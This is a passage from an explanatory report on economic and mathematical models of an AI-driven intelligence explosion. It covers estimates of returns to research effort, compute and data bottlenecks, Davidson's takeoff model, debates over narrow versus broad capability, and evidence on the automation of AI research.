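The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, A's percentage growth rate falls by 29% each time A doubles, unless research effort increases.

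With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows down in percentage terms. If AI does all the research, L grows along with A. The reason is simplest if A measures the cost of running a model, because doubling A then lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If A measures training efficiency, doubling it produces a more capable model instead, and forecasters have to assume that this is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. Either way, replacing L with A (in suitable units) and dividing by A gives the pace of progress, meaning the percentage growth rate:

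(dA/dt)/A = A^(λ−β)

The pace rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, the returns to research effort, is the number of times A doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The table shows what happens when β is 0.5 and A rises a hundredfold. The last column assumes A initially doubles every 4.5 months.

| r | λ | Pace after A has risen a hundredfold | Time the rise takes |
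|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.63 times the starting pace | 38 months |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | unchanged | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.6 times | 24 months |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 7.9 times | 13 months |

An r slightly above 1 therefore produces mild acceleration for a long time. The acceleration also depends on β. If β were 1, an r of 1.2 would raise the pace 2.5-fold instead of 1.6-fold.

### Estimates of r

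Nobody can yet observe research done entirely by AI, so researchers estimate r from the history of human research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared growth in research effort, measured by the number of published papers, with growth in software efficiency for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models.

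The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible interval for language models is entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21), but the intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in either.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers since late 2022. In continuous annual growth rates, compute grew by 1.3 (about 3.7-fold a year), staff by 0.85 (2.3-fold) and efficiency by 1.1 (threefold). If compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort, these figures give

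r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The choice of measure is therefore enough to move r across the threshold. Both measures also leave out ideas from elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, which were inspired by work in computer vision that a count of language papers would exclude. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would raise r. But compute grew rapidly throughout the period, and some apparent gains from better algorithms may have depended on that growth, which would make the estimates of r too high.

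The model may also fail at extreme speeds. Economists developed it for economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so in the model infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, even though in reality they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

### From r to a tenfold pace

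Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress could accelerate if the central estimates were right. They average λ and β over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and r of about 1.4. Each doubling of A then raises the pace by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, the pace is more than ten times what it was at the start, so progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

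This result requires AI to do all the research, r to stay at its estimated value, and no shortage of compute or data to get in the way. It also depends on the other numbers:

- A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Most models limit λ to 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the calculation gives 23 months.
- A first doubling in 4.5 months corresponds to a more than sixfold rise in efficiency per year. If A only triples each year, as several estimates suggest, the tenfold pace takes 29 months.
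- The calculation starts from today's pace. A developer that had just gained millions of automated researchers might start much faster.

How much A can still improve also matters. In the main calculation, A grows about 370-fold before the pace reaches ten times its starting value. With r at 1.2 and the same β, A would have to grow about 90,000-fold to reach the same pace. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, so a loop that starts only slightly above the threshold could run out of improvements before the pace increased dramatically.

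### The loop before full automation

People still do part of the research, so L does not yet grow in proportion to A. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that applies in the meantime. It uses elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Progress sustains its own acceleration, without more people or compute, if

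(return to research) × (elasticity of research effort to AI capability) × (elasticity of capability to A) > 1

The first factor plays the same role as r, but covers compute as well as labour. If AI did all the research and the workforce grew in proportion to A, the other two factors would multiply to 1 and the condition would reduce to r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that the first factor is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third factor, they find that a 1% increase in effective training compute adds about 0.065 ECI points, so a tenfold increase adds about 15 points.

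These two values determine how much each ECI point must raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. Suppose a new algorithm raises A by 1% and so adds 0.065 ECI points. If each full point raises research productivity by about 15%, then 0.065 points raise it by 1%, which eventually produces another 1% improvement in A, and the loop sustains itself. Below 15% per point, each round brings a smaller improvement than the one before.

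The best available estimate is that each point raises productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% for each of the 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase over the same 16 points. At 9%, a 1% improvement in A leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, so AI speeds up research but each further gain is smaller than the last.

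### The weakest inputs

The gap between 9% and 15% is less certain than it looks. The fourfold figure comes from people's own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. It also covers only labour, and engineers who work four times as fast with the same number of chips do less than four times as much research. But 9% is an average over many model releases, and an extra ECI point probably helps research more now than it did in early 2025.

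The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Published estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small-scale pretraining to tenfold for the whole training process. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research inputs still tripled, the first factor would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. That is below the estimated 9%, which would suggest that the loop is already self-sustaining.

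The middle factor can also be estimated from spending. If a company divides its budget efficiently, 1% more AI labour increases research effort by 1% multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending. An older study suggests that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15–30% more AI researchers of the same quality. To reach the 15% threshold, AI labour would have to account for about half of research spending under the 30% estimate, and all of it under the 15% estimate.

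There is almost no public data on that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but the share could still be small if it started out tiny. Better figures on spending and on the compute behind recent models would do more to settle the question than refining the growth model further.

A test by METR suggests that extra AI labour can quickly stop helping. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, where human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. They found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The cost curve comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence about larger projects.

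AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose training has two equally expensive stages, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and further progress depends on the stage that AI cannot improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes a great deal of compute. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of released models. If the number of automated researchers grows while the number of chips stays fixed, each researcher has less compute.

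How much this slows progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, for instance by picking better ones. Ho and Whitfill consider a moderate case in which compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, leaving only a third of r. Their estimates of r then fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, so the loop fades in all three fields.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute. Their baseline model suggests that labour can replace compute easily. But when they assume that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the same data suggest that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. Better algorithms would not remove this limit, because they make experiments and frontier training equally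 more efficient. The data on wages and research compute are too limited to show which model is right.

Small experiments sometimes predict results at large scale, as the pretraining scaling law does for loss. AI researchers might find better ways to extrapolate from them, reducing the need for frontier-scale experiments. Compute and labour have also grown at very different rates in the past without either becoming an absolute limit, although this is less reassuring if the scarce input is experiments near the size of the largest models.

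A limit can also be far away. Economists often combine two inputs with the formula

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is experimental compute and a more negative ρ makes the inputs harder to substitute. If K and L both start at 1 and ρ is −0.2, unlimited AI labour raises research output 32-fold. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* similarly gives a limit of about 30-fold. That rules out endless acceleration, but it would still fit a year of progress into 12 days.

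Developers could add chips over time, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for them. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger model. The loop is slower than the software loop because factories and data centres take years to build.

### Algorithms that need scale

A shortage of training compute could limit the loop too, because some algorithms work much better in large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that pretraining efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. The transformer, for instance, brings much larger gains with a lot of compute than with little.

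Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect until the developer gets more compute. Automated researchers could find excellent algorithms and be unable to benefit from them.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less discouraging explanation of the historical pattern. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. If their compute stopped growing, they could look for ways to get more out of smaller training runs. Past evidence does not show how successful that search would be.

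### How fast the loop can turn

Even with plenty of compute, the time needed to train models limits the loop. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling of A takes about 15 days, whereas a frontier training run can take three months or more. Developers could improve an existing model repeatedly with further training, and more efficient methods could shorten the runs, but it is unclear how much either would help.

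*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines this limit mathematically. In the growth model, every gain in A, however small, immediately speeds up research, and with r above 1, A reaches infinity by a fixed date. Ord instead treats progress as a series of steps. Each step takes one generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to go once around the loop. He proves that A can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. If there is a minimum generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but A remains finite at every date as long as the improvement in each step is finite.

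An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the difference. Suppose AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then happen within four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the acceleration stops after the fourth. Each later doubling takes three months, so speed grows 16-fold a year.

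Ord thinks a real explosion might similarly go through several phases. Progress would accelerate as AI took over research and shortened the generation time, then continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate once that time stopped falling, and finally level off. He does not regard this as safe, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. He also warns that one cannot tell from a period of rising growth rates how the process will end, because that depends on how later improvements behave.

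*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a related model that compares the loop to an epidemic. The model's reproduction number measures how much further improvement a small gain in capability causes, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. If that number is 1.5 and each development cycle takes six months, the effect of a gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however much research the developer does in each cycle.

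Burtsev also shows that companies can form a self-amplifying loop together even if none has one alone. Suppose a gain at either of two companies leads to 0.6 times as much further improvement at the same company and 0.5 times as much at the other. If both start with equal gains, each improves by 1.1 times as much in the next round. Estimates based on a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

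### One number for capability

These models all represent AI research ability as a single number, so in them enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly doubt that unlimited copies of GPT-2 would have much effect on the world.

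Tadepalli replaces the single number with two quantities. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute can do on the tasks AI can perform, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform. If only efficiency grows, human researchers become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's estimate of how easily tasks can replace one another, unlimited AI labour would raise research output about sixfold if AI could perform half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could perform 90%. If only capability grows, a fixed amount of compute has to be spread over more tasks.

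Each quantity therefore has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that sampled each input from its uncertainty distribution, acceleration was self-sustaining 49% of the time. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

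The 49% figure covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. The capability estimate is based on the growth of METR's time horizons, which mostly measure tasks that a program can score. If AI improves more slowly at choosing research directions than at completing such tasks, capability could be the tighter limit after all.

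Ord notes that many recent models of an intelligence explosion really describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. He thinks performance may level off on tasks whose results can't be checked reliably. If it does, efficiency could rise enormously while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

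## Takeoff when abilities transfer only in part

An AI company could automate most of its own research and still produce models that would run a hospital badly. A growth model with one number for capability can't describe this, because in such a model whatever makes AI better at research also makes it better at running hospitals. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore uses two numbers, one for narrow capability, which feeds back into algorithmic efficiency (A), and one for broad capability, which does not.

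### When broad capability accelerates too

How much broad capability gains from better algorithms depends on the pass-through (ε), the percentage by which it rises when A rises by 1%. If ε is constant, then

rise in broad capability = (rise in A)^ε

Suppose automated researchers raise A a hundredfold. With ε at 0.5, broad capability rises tenfold. With ε at 0.1, it rises only 1.6-fold.

A low pass-through makes the broad gains smaller, but it doesn't stop them from accelerating. If A starts to grow twice as fast and ε stays at 0.1, broad capability also grows twice as fast as before. Acceleration is at risk only if ε falls as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for broad acceleration that can be written as

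E + d ln ε / d ln A > 1

E is the percentage by which a 1% rise in A raises the rate of further improvement (dA/dt), including the feedback through narrow capability. If E is above 1, A accelerates without more people or compute. The second term, the superelasticity, is the percentage change in ε for each 1% rise in A. If the superelasticity is negative enough, A can accelerate while broad capability does not.

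The averages that Chan and colleagues use for fully automated research give an E of 1.39, so A grows 31% faster each time it doubles. If ε fell by 24% with each doubling, that would cancel the speedup, and broad capability would grow at a steady rate. Starting from an ε of 0.5, a hundredfold rise in A would then raise broad capability 2.9-fold, compared with tenfold if ε stayed at 0.5. If ε fell any faster, broad progress would slow.

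The pass-through might fall if ordinary scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at optimizing algorithms but other practical work needs data that better algorithms do not supply. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity is close to zero for capability as the Epoch Capabilities Index measures it, because scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This is weak evidence about broad capability, because the index covers only work that someone has found a way to score, and the pass-through to management or diplomacy could fall without affecting scores.

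The line between the two capabilities is also less sharp than in the model. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include mathematics and much of programming, where results are easy to check. It would therefore have large but very uneven economic effects. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Spurts that stall

Uneven progress can also weaken the loop itself, as in the growth spurts that fade when AI improves only one stage of training. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of two necessary stages whose costs add up, overall efficiency is given by

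1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

The table shows what happens if the stages start out equally efficient and AI improves only A₂.

| Rise in A₂ | Rise in A | Effect on A of a further 1% rise in A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.50% |
| 2-fold | 1.33-fold | 0.33% |
| 10-fold | 1.82-fold | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 0.01% |

Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement in A₂. The loop might sustain itself at first but not a few doublings later, even though AI is still just as good at improving A₂.

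A spurt can also end because one part of the process is near its limit. If the code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, further improvements can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making trained models run faster, and less with designing new architectures, which takes expensive training runs to test. A stalled spurt could resume if AI later became good at the work it had helped with less.

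### Davidson's compute-centric model

An earlier takeoff model, from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, handles differences between tasks in another way. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organizations could arrange it within a year, whether or not they did.

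Davidson's takeoff therefore mostly covers AI's progress to human-level performance across cognitive work. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all of this work, to follow in less than a year.

The model measures progress by the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

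In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of tasks once a training run reaches the equivalent of 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms, and all tasks at 10³⁶. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he considered anything from one to eight plausible. In his simulation, crossing the gap took about 12 years with human investment alone, and about five when AI gradually took over research and other work along the way. Davidson then ran the model many times, varying the inputs to reflect his uncertainty about them. The median crossing time was 2.9 years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

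#### Why harder remaining tasks lengthen takeoff

In this model, the length of takeoff is roughly the size of the gap divided by the speed of crossing it. The gap is larger if the last tasks to be automated are much harder than the early ones. For example, AI might learn a fifth of cognitive work from ten-second training samples but need month-long samples for the rest. A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, so Davidson put the gap in that case at more than five orders of magnitude. In a simplified calculation without AI automation, each additional order of magnitude takes about two and a half years.

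His probabilities also depend heavily on how much compute it takes to train AI that can do everything. They are conditional on such AI arriving by 2100.

| Length of takeoff | Median training requirement of 10³⁶ operations | Median training requirement of 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

A lower requirement shortens takeoff partly because it limits the gap. Davidson thought that 10²⁷ operations would not be enough for the 20% mark, so a requirement of 10³⁶ allows a gap of up to nine orders of magnitude, while a requirement of 10³¹ allows at most four. Developers could also cross the gap faster. If advanced AI is easy to train, the largest training run will still use a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, and developers can quickly increase that share.

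For a given training requirement, though, a longer takeoff means full automation arrives earlier. When the gap is wide, AI can do 20% of tasks, and so speed up research, well before it can do the rest. In Davidson's simulations, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three.

#### What the model leaves out

Davidson recognized that AI would find some tasks much easier, including those with plentiful data or easily checked answers. But in his model these differences affect only how much effective compute each task needs. Enough effective compute eventually automates every task, and data and training environments are not separate inputs. The model therefore can't represent a task that AI keeps doing badly because nobody has the data or environments to train it.

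In Davidson's model, takeoff is shorter because AI research is easier to automate than other work. AI might already do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy, and the faster research then helps automate every remaining task. But if the pass-through to broad capability is low, this head start mainly widens the gap in automation between research and other work.

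#### Newer inputs

Researchers have since replaced several of Davidson's inputs with estimates based on later data, which Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli collect.

| Input | Davidson's assumption in 2023 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.3-fold a year at first | 3-fold a year for pretraining; 3.5-fold to 10-fold for the whole training process |
| Research staff | growth of 20–25% a year | 2-fold to 3-fold a year at frontier companies |
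| AI computing power worldwide | about 1.6-fold a year once investors see AI's potential | 3.3-fold a year |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 1.25 | central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models |

The staff figures are not strictly comparable, because frontier companies have grown faster than the field as a whole. The compute used in notable training runs has grown fourfold to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continued and software efficiency tripled each year, effective compute would grow about 12-fold to 15-fold a year. Developers would then cross Davidson's gap in roughly three and a half years, even without any speed-up from automation, compared with eight years in the simplified calculation. However, data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, and better growth figures don't help estimate the width of the gap.

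### Partial transfer within AI research

AI research also includes both tasks that suit current training methods and tasks that don't, so weak transfer could hold back the loop before it reaches the wider economy. To estimate how fast AI's share of research tasks (his measure of capability) is growing, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task up to its METR time horizon and none beyond it. Long tasks become rarer in METR's suite at a rate that implies each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people still did half of the research, four doublings would reduce their share to about 1%.

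By this measure, capability grows more than fast enough to sustain acceleration. With Tadepalli's other estimates unchanged, the time horizon's doubling time could rise from about four months to 15 before capability grew too slowly. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of his simulations. Capability met its condition but efficiency did not in 37% of simulations, and the reverse happened in 7%. Both conditions held in 49%, but he warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations only reflect the spread of the published estimates.

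The favourable result for capability depends on task length being a good measure of difficulty. In Tadepalli's model, an hour spent deciding which research direction to abandon is easier to automate than two days of debugging. If AI improves much more slowly at such decisions than at METR's software tasks, people could keep doing a small but essential share of the work.

How much that share would slow research depends on how well other tasks can make up for it. If they couldn't at all, unlimited AI labour would raise research output only tenfold, instead of about 370-fold, when AI can do 90% of the tasks. Tadepalli includes that extreme case in his range of uncertainty.

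### The data-bottleneck argument

Even if AI research became fully automated, a lack of data might delay broad capability. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automated researchers inside a data centre would not quickly produce AI that surpasses people in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to raise its benchmark scores without becoming equally good at the work the benchmarks are meant to measure.

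Reed argues that models become good at what they practise, but that AI companies lack material for them to practise on for most work, because the internet contains descriptions of the work rather than records of people doing it. Code is an exception, since the text of a program is the work itself. The card game Dominion is his example of the usual case. Claude has read plenty of strategy guides and can write convincing advice about the game, but does not play it very well. He compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

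Better sample efficiency lets a model learn more from each example, but Reed points out that it doesn't help when there are no relevant examples. He also doubts that simulation can supply them. Automated researchers cannot tell whether a simulated negotiation is realistic if they have no results from real ones. Some of the information also does not exist until people act. Millions of customers reveal what they want by choosing among real products, and no amount of thinking in a data centre can fully predict those choices. Reed concludes that broad ability will come from deploying AI throughout the economy and learning from the results, which is slow and expensive.

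In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed says that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, AI developers would need months of recordings to begin. He expects the first attempt to fail, and thinks delays of this kind could stretch a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, describes a similar shortage of experts. To train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there are few to hire.

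If Reed is right, slow adoption of AI would also slow the growth of its abilities. Davidson treated the two as largely separate. He expected AI to become capable of nearly all cognitive work within a few years of reaching the 20% mark, and businesses to take about ten years to put it to use. But if AI needs experience from hospitals to become good at running them, hospitals that are reluctant to use it also keep it from improving.

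### The reply: better learning algorithms

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that today's algorithms would need far too much data to automate the whole economy. But it expects automated researchers to develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, or more so. AI would then need only about as many examples of a job as a human trainee does, and companies could collect those within months. Progress would come in three phases:

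1. Developers continue to scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research.
2. Automated researchers rapidly improve AI software, including its sample efficiency, while abilities in other fields may lag behind.
3. AI learns thousands of specific jobs from real-world data.

The reply relies on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero's learning algorithm worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is of little use for Go. Similarly, researchers could develop an efficient algorithm on digital tasks and later use it to train a network in medicine, even if practice on the digital tasks taught no medicine.

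AlphaZero is only modest evidence that a sample-efficient algorithm developed on one kind of task will stay efficient on others, because every game it learned came with a perfect simulator. The transformer has spread much further, but developers still needed large amounts of data in each new field, so its history shows only that an architecture can be general. Human learning is a better example, because it evolved long before string theory existed and people can still learn string theory.

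Reed objects that researchers need a varied set of real problems to tell which learning algorithm is best. Forethought replies that AI companies will have some real tasks to test on, including AI research itself. A company could test this by developing an algorithm on software and games, then measuring how many examples the algorithm needs to learn an unrelated job, such as handling insurance claims.

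Much of the remaining disagreement is about time. Reed is right that an efficient learner can't learn from data that do not exist, but a few months of deployment could produce useful data on any job where results come quickly, likely including customer service and bookkeeping. This argument is weaker for work such as drug development or running a company, where one result can take years.

#### Data shortages inside the research loop

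Forethought also considers whether a lack of data could stop the automated research itself. Current models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations, examples and programs that use it. If AI invented a replacement, it would have no such material to learn from, and might be worse at working with the replacement than with existing methods. AI would also have to produce training examples better than any that human experts can provide. This may matter a great deal, because much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress could come from better data.

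Forethought expects these problems to slow the loop but not prevent acceleration, because they make every step harder by a similar amount. If every doubling of A in Chan and colleagues' calculation took 50% longer, the nine doublings would take 26 months instead of 17, but each would still be shorter than the last. This argument fails if the problems keep getting worse. The doublings would stop getting shorter if difficulty rose enough at each step to make that step take 31% longer than it would have at the previous step's difficulty.

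Forethought regards algorithms that work well only with more training compute as a greater threat to the loop. If holding compute fixed halved the pace of progress, r would also halve, from 1.4 to 0.7 in Chan and colleagues' case, and the loop would fade.

### Three paths compared

These models allow at least three paths. The table uses the same hundredfold improvement for each, but on the last path the improvement affects only one of two equally costly stages of training.

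| Path | Rise in A | Pass-through (ε) | Rise in broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, fast takeoff | 100-fold | 0.5 | 10-fold |
| Fast but narrow takeoff | 100-fold | 0.1 | 1.6-fold |
| Spurt that stalls | 2-fold | 0.5 | 1.4-fold |

A broad, fast takeoff requires both a self-sustaining research loop and a pass-through that stays high. The pass-through could stay high because skills transfer well, or because automated researchers find an algorithm that learns new jobs quickly. Companies can use better software in their own research almost immediately, as Chan and colleagues note, so neither path with a hundredfold rise in A would have to wait for new chip factories. On the broad path, law, medicine and management would change soon after AI research did, and governments would have little time to respond.

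On the narrow path, AI might solve famous problems in mathematics and find new materials through computational chemistry while making slow progress in less predictable work. A company or government with the best systems could still gain a large advantage over its rivals. Experience would become scarce, so organizations with detailed records of their own work could charge a lot for access to them. Reed suggests that AI companies might also enter industries one at a time and run the businesses themselves to get the data.

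Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow system, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, could discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that can update its weights during deployment. Broad capability could then rise quickly after a long delay, as in Byrnes's later but more sudden takeoff. But they also think automated researchers might be good at steady optimization and poor at such breakthroughs, in which case the loop would keep improving the same narrow abilities.

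A spurt that stalls could look much like a broad or narrow takeoff at first, because AI research speeds up in all three cases. Developers could detect it by tracking each part of training separately and checking whether the parts that AI improves least make up a growing share of the cost. To tell a broad takeoff from a narrow one, they would also have to measure progress on hard-to-score work, which the usual benchmarks leave out.

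## Evidence from the automation of AI research

Every takeoff path that depends on a research loop requires AI to do much of the work of AI research. By November 2026, AI was doing a good deal of that work at the leading companies. Most of the evidence about how much this speeds up progress concerns well-specified tasks, with much less about the judgement needed to direct them.

### Which parts of AI research suit current training

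The kinds of work in AI research differ in the five properties that make a task hard to train on. The ratings below are rough, since practice varies between companies and projects.

| Part of the research | Length of one attempt | Clear success? | Cost of feedback | Replay | Past examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | minutes to weeks | mostly | low | easy | very many |
| Running experiments | hours to months | mostly | depends on scale | easy at small scale | many |
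| Tuning a training method | hours to months | yes, if a number captures the goal | depends on scale | easy at small scale | many |
| Judging results | hours to months | partly | high if only a larger run can settle the matter | partial | fewer |
| Choosing questions | months to years | rarely | very high | hardly possible | few |

Of the tasks in AI research, writing code suits current training methods best. In April 2026, METR reported that agents could do some coding tasks that take people weeks, such as reimplementing a program of 16,000 lines, where the original program shows what the correct output is. Running and tuning small experiments also suits these methods, because a developer can repeat a one-hour training run a thousand times from the same starting point. A developer can't do that with a run that occupies a data centre for three months.

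Judging results means deciding whether an improvement is real and whether it will hold up in a larger model. Companies could build training tasks for this from their own records, by showing a model the early results of an old experiment and asking it to predict what happened at full scale. The number of large runs a company has done limits how many of these tasks it can build. Training a model to choose research questions is harder still, because the records contain only the ideas that people pursued, and nobody knows what the abandoned ones would have produced.

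### Patel's analogy with mathematics

In his essay of 13 November, Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI is already good at, such as finding counterexamples. AI is weak at building new theories, which matters a great deal in mathematics because people value many conjectures mainly for the theories they might inspire. AI companies, however, want training recipes that work, and Patel points out that deep learning has advanced for a decade and a half without much new theory. A system that worked through thousands of possible improvements would therefore be far more valuable to an AI company than one that worked through random conjectures would be to mathematicians.

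Patel expects AI to find many overlooked combinations of existing ideas, because it is extremely persistent and knows the neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, which Sholto Douglas of Anthropic believes people could have invented two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to train in parallel and carry information across long sequences. But hindsight makes the transformer look easier to find than it was, because researchers had many other promising ideas at the time and had to test them to find out which worked.

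The analogy is weakest in testing. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, but a training experiment returns a noisy number. Suppose agents try 1,000 changes that make no real difference, using a test that wrongly reports an improvement 5% of the time. About 50 of the changes will look like successes. Repeating the test on those 50 will leave only two or three, so noise is manageable when experiments take little compute. But repeating small-scale experiments can't show whether a change will also help a frontier model, and some of the most valuable algorithms bring large gains only at scale.

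### Objections and replies

Patel answered his critics on 24 November. One reader who uses AI at work every day wrote that he saw nothing like what the essay described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but he claims that AI unusually good at AI research would produce better general models and lead to as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. OpenAI released those models in 2020 and 2026, so he is predicting roughly a sixfold increase in pace, about three times the increase METR found at Anthropic.

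In reply to Cindy Wu's objection about metrics, Patel suggests several measures besides prediction error that would apply to any learning algorithm. Two examples are how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The video-game test already exists in ARC-AGI-3, but practice on similar games may explain some of the recent gains, so even a good metric can lose its value once developers train for it. The relativity test would be harder to train for, but each trial would require a new model, and nearly all the early trials would fail.

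Wu also argued that good metrics depend on data and training environments that someone has to build. In reply, Patel cites his study with Princeton student Jerry Han, which compared public pretraining datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did. The data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. This is a good answer for pretraining but a weaker one for reinforcement learning, where developers still hire specialists in fields such as finance and security to design the environments.

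### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November is the most thorough outside study of whether AI is speeding up AI research. According to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

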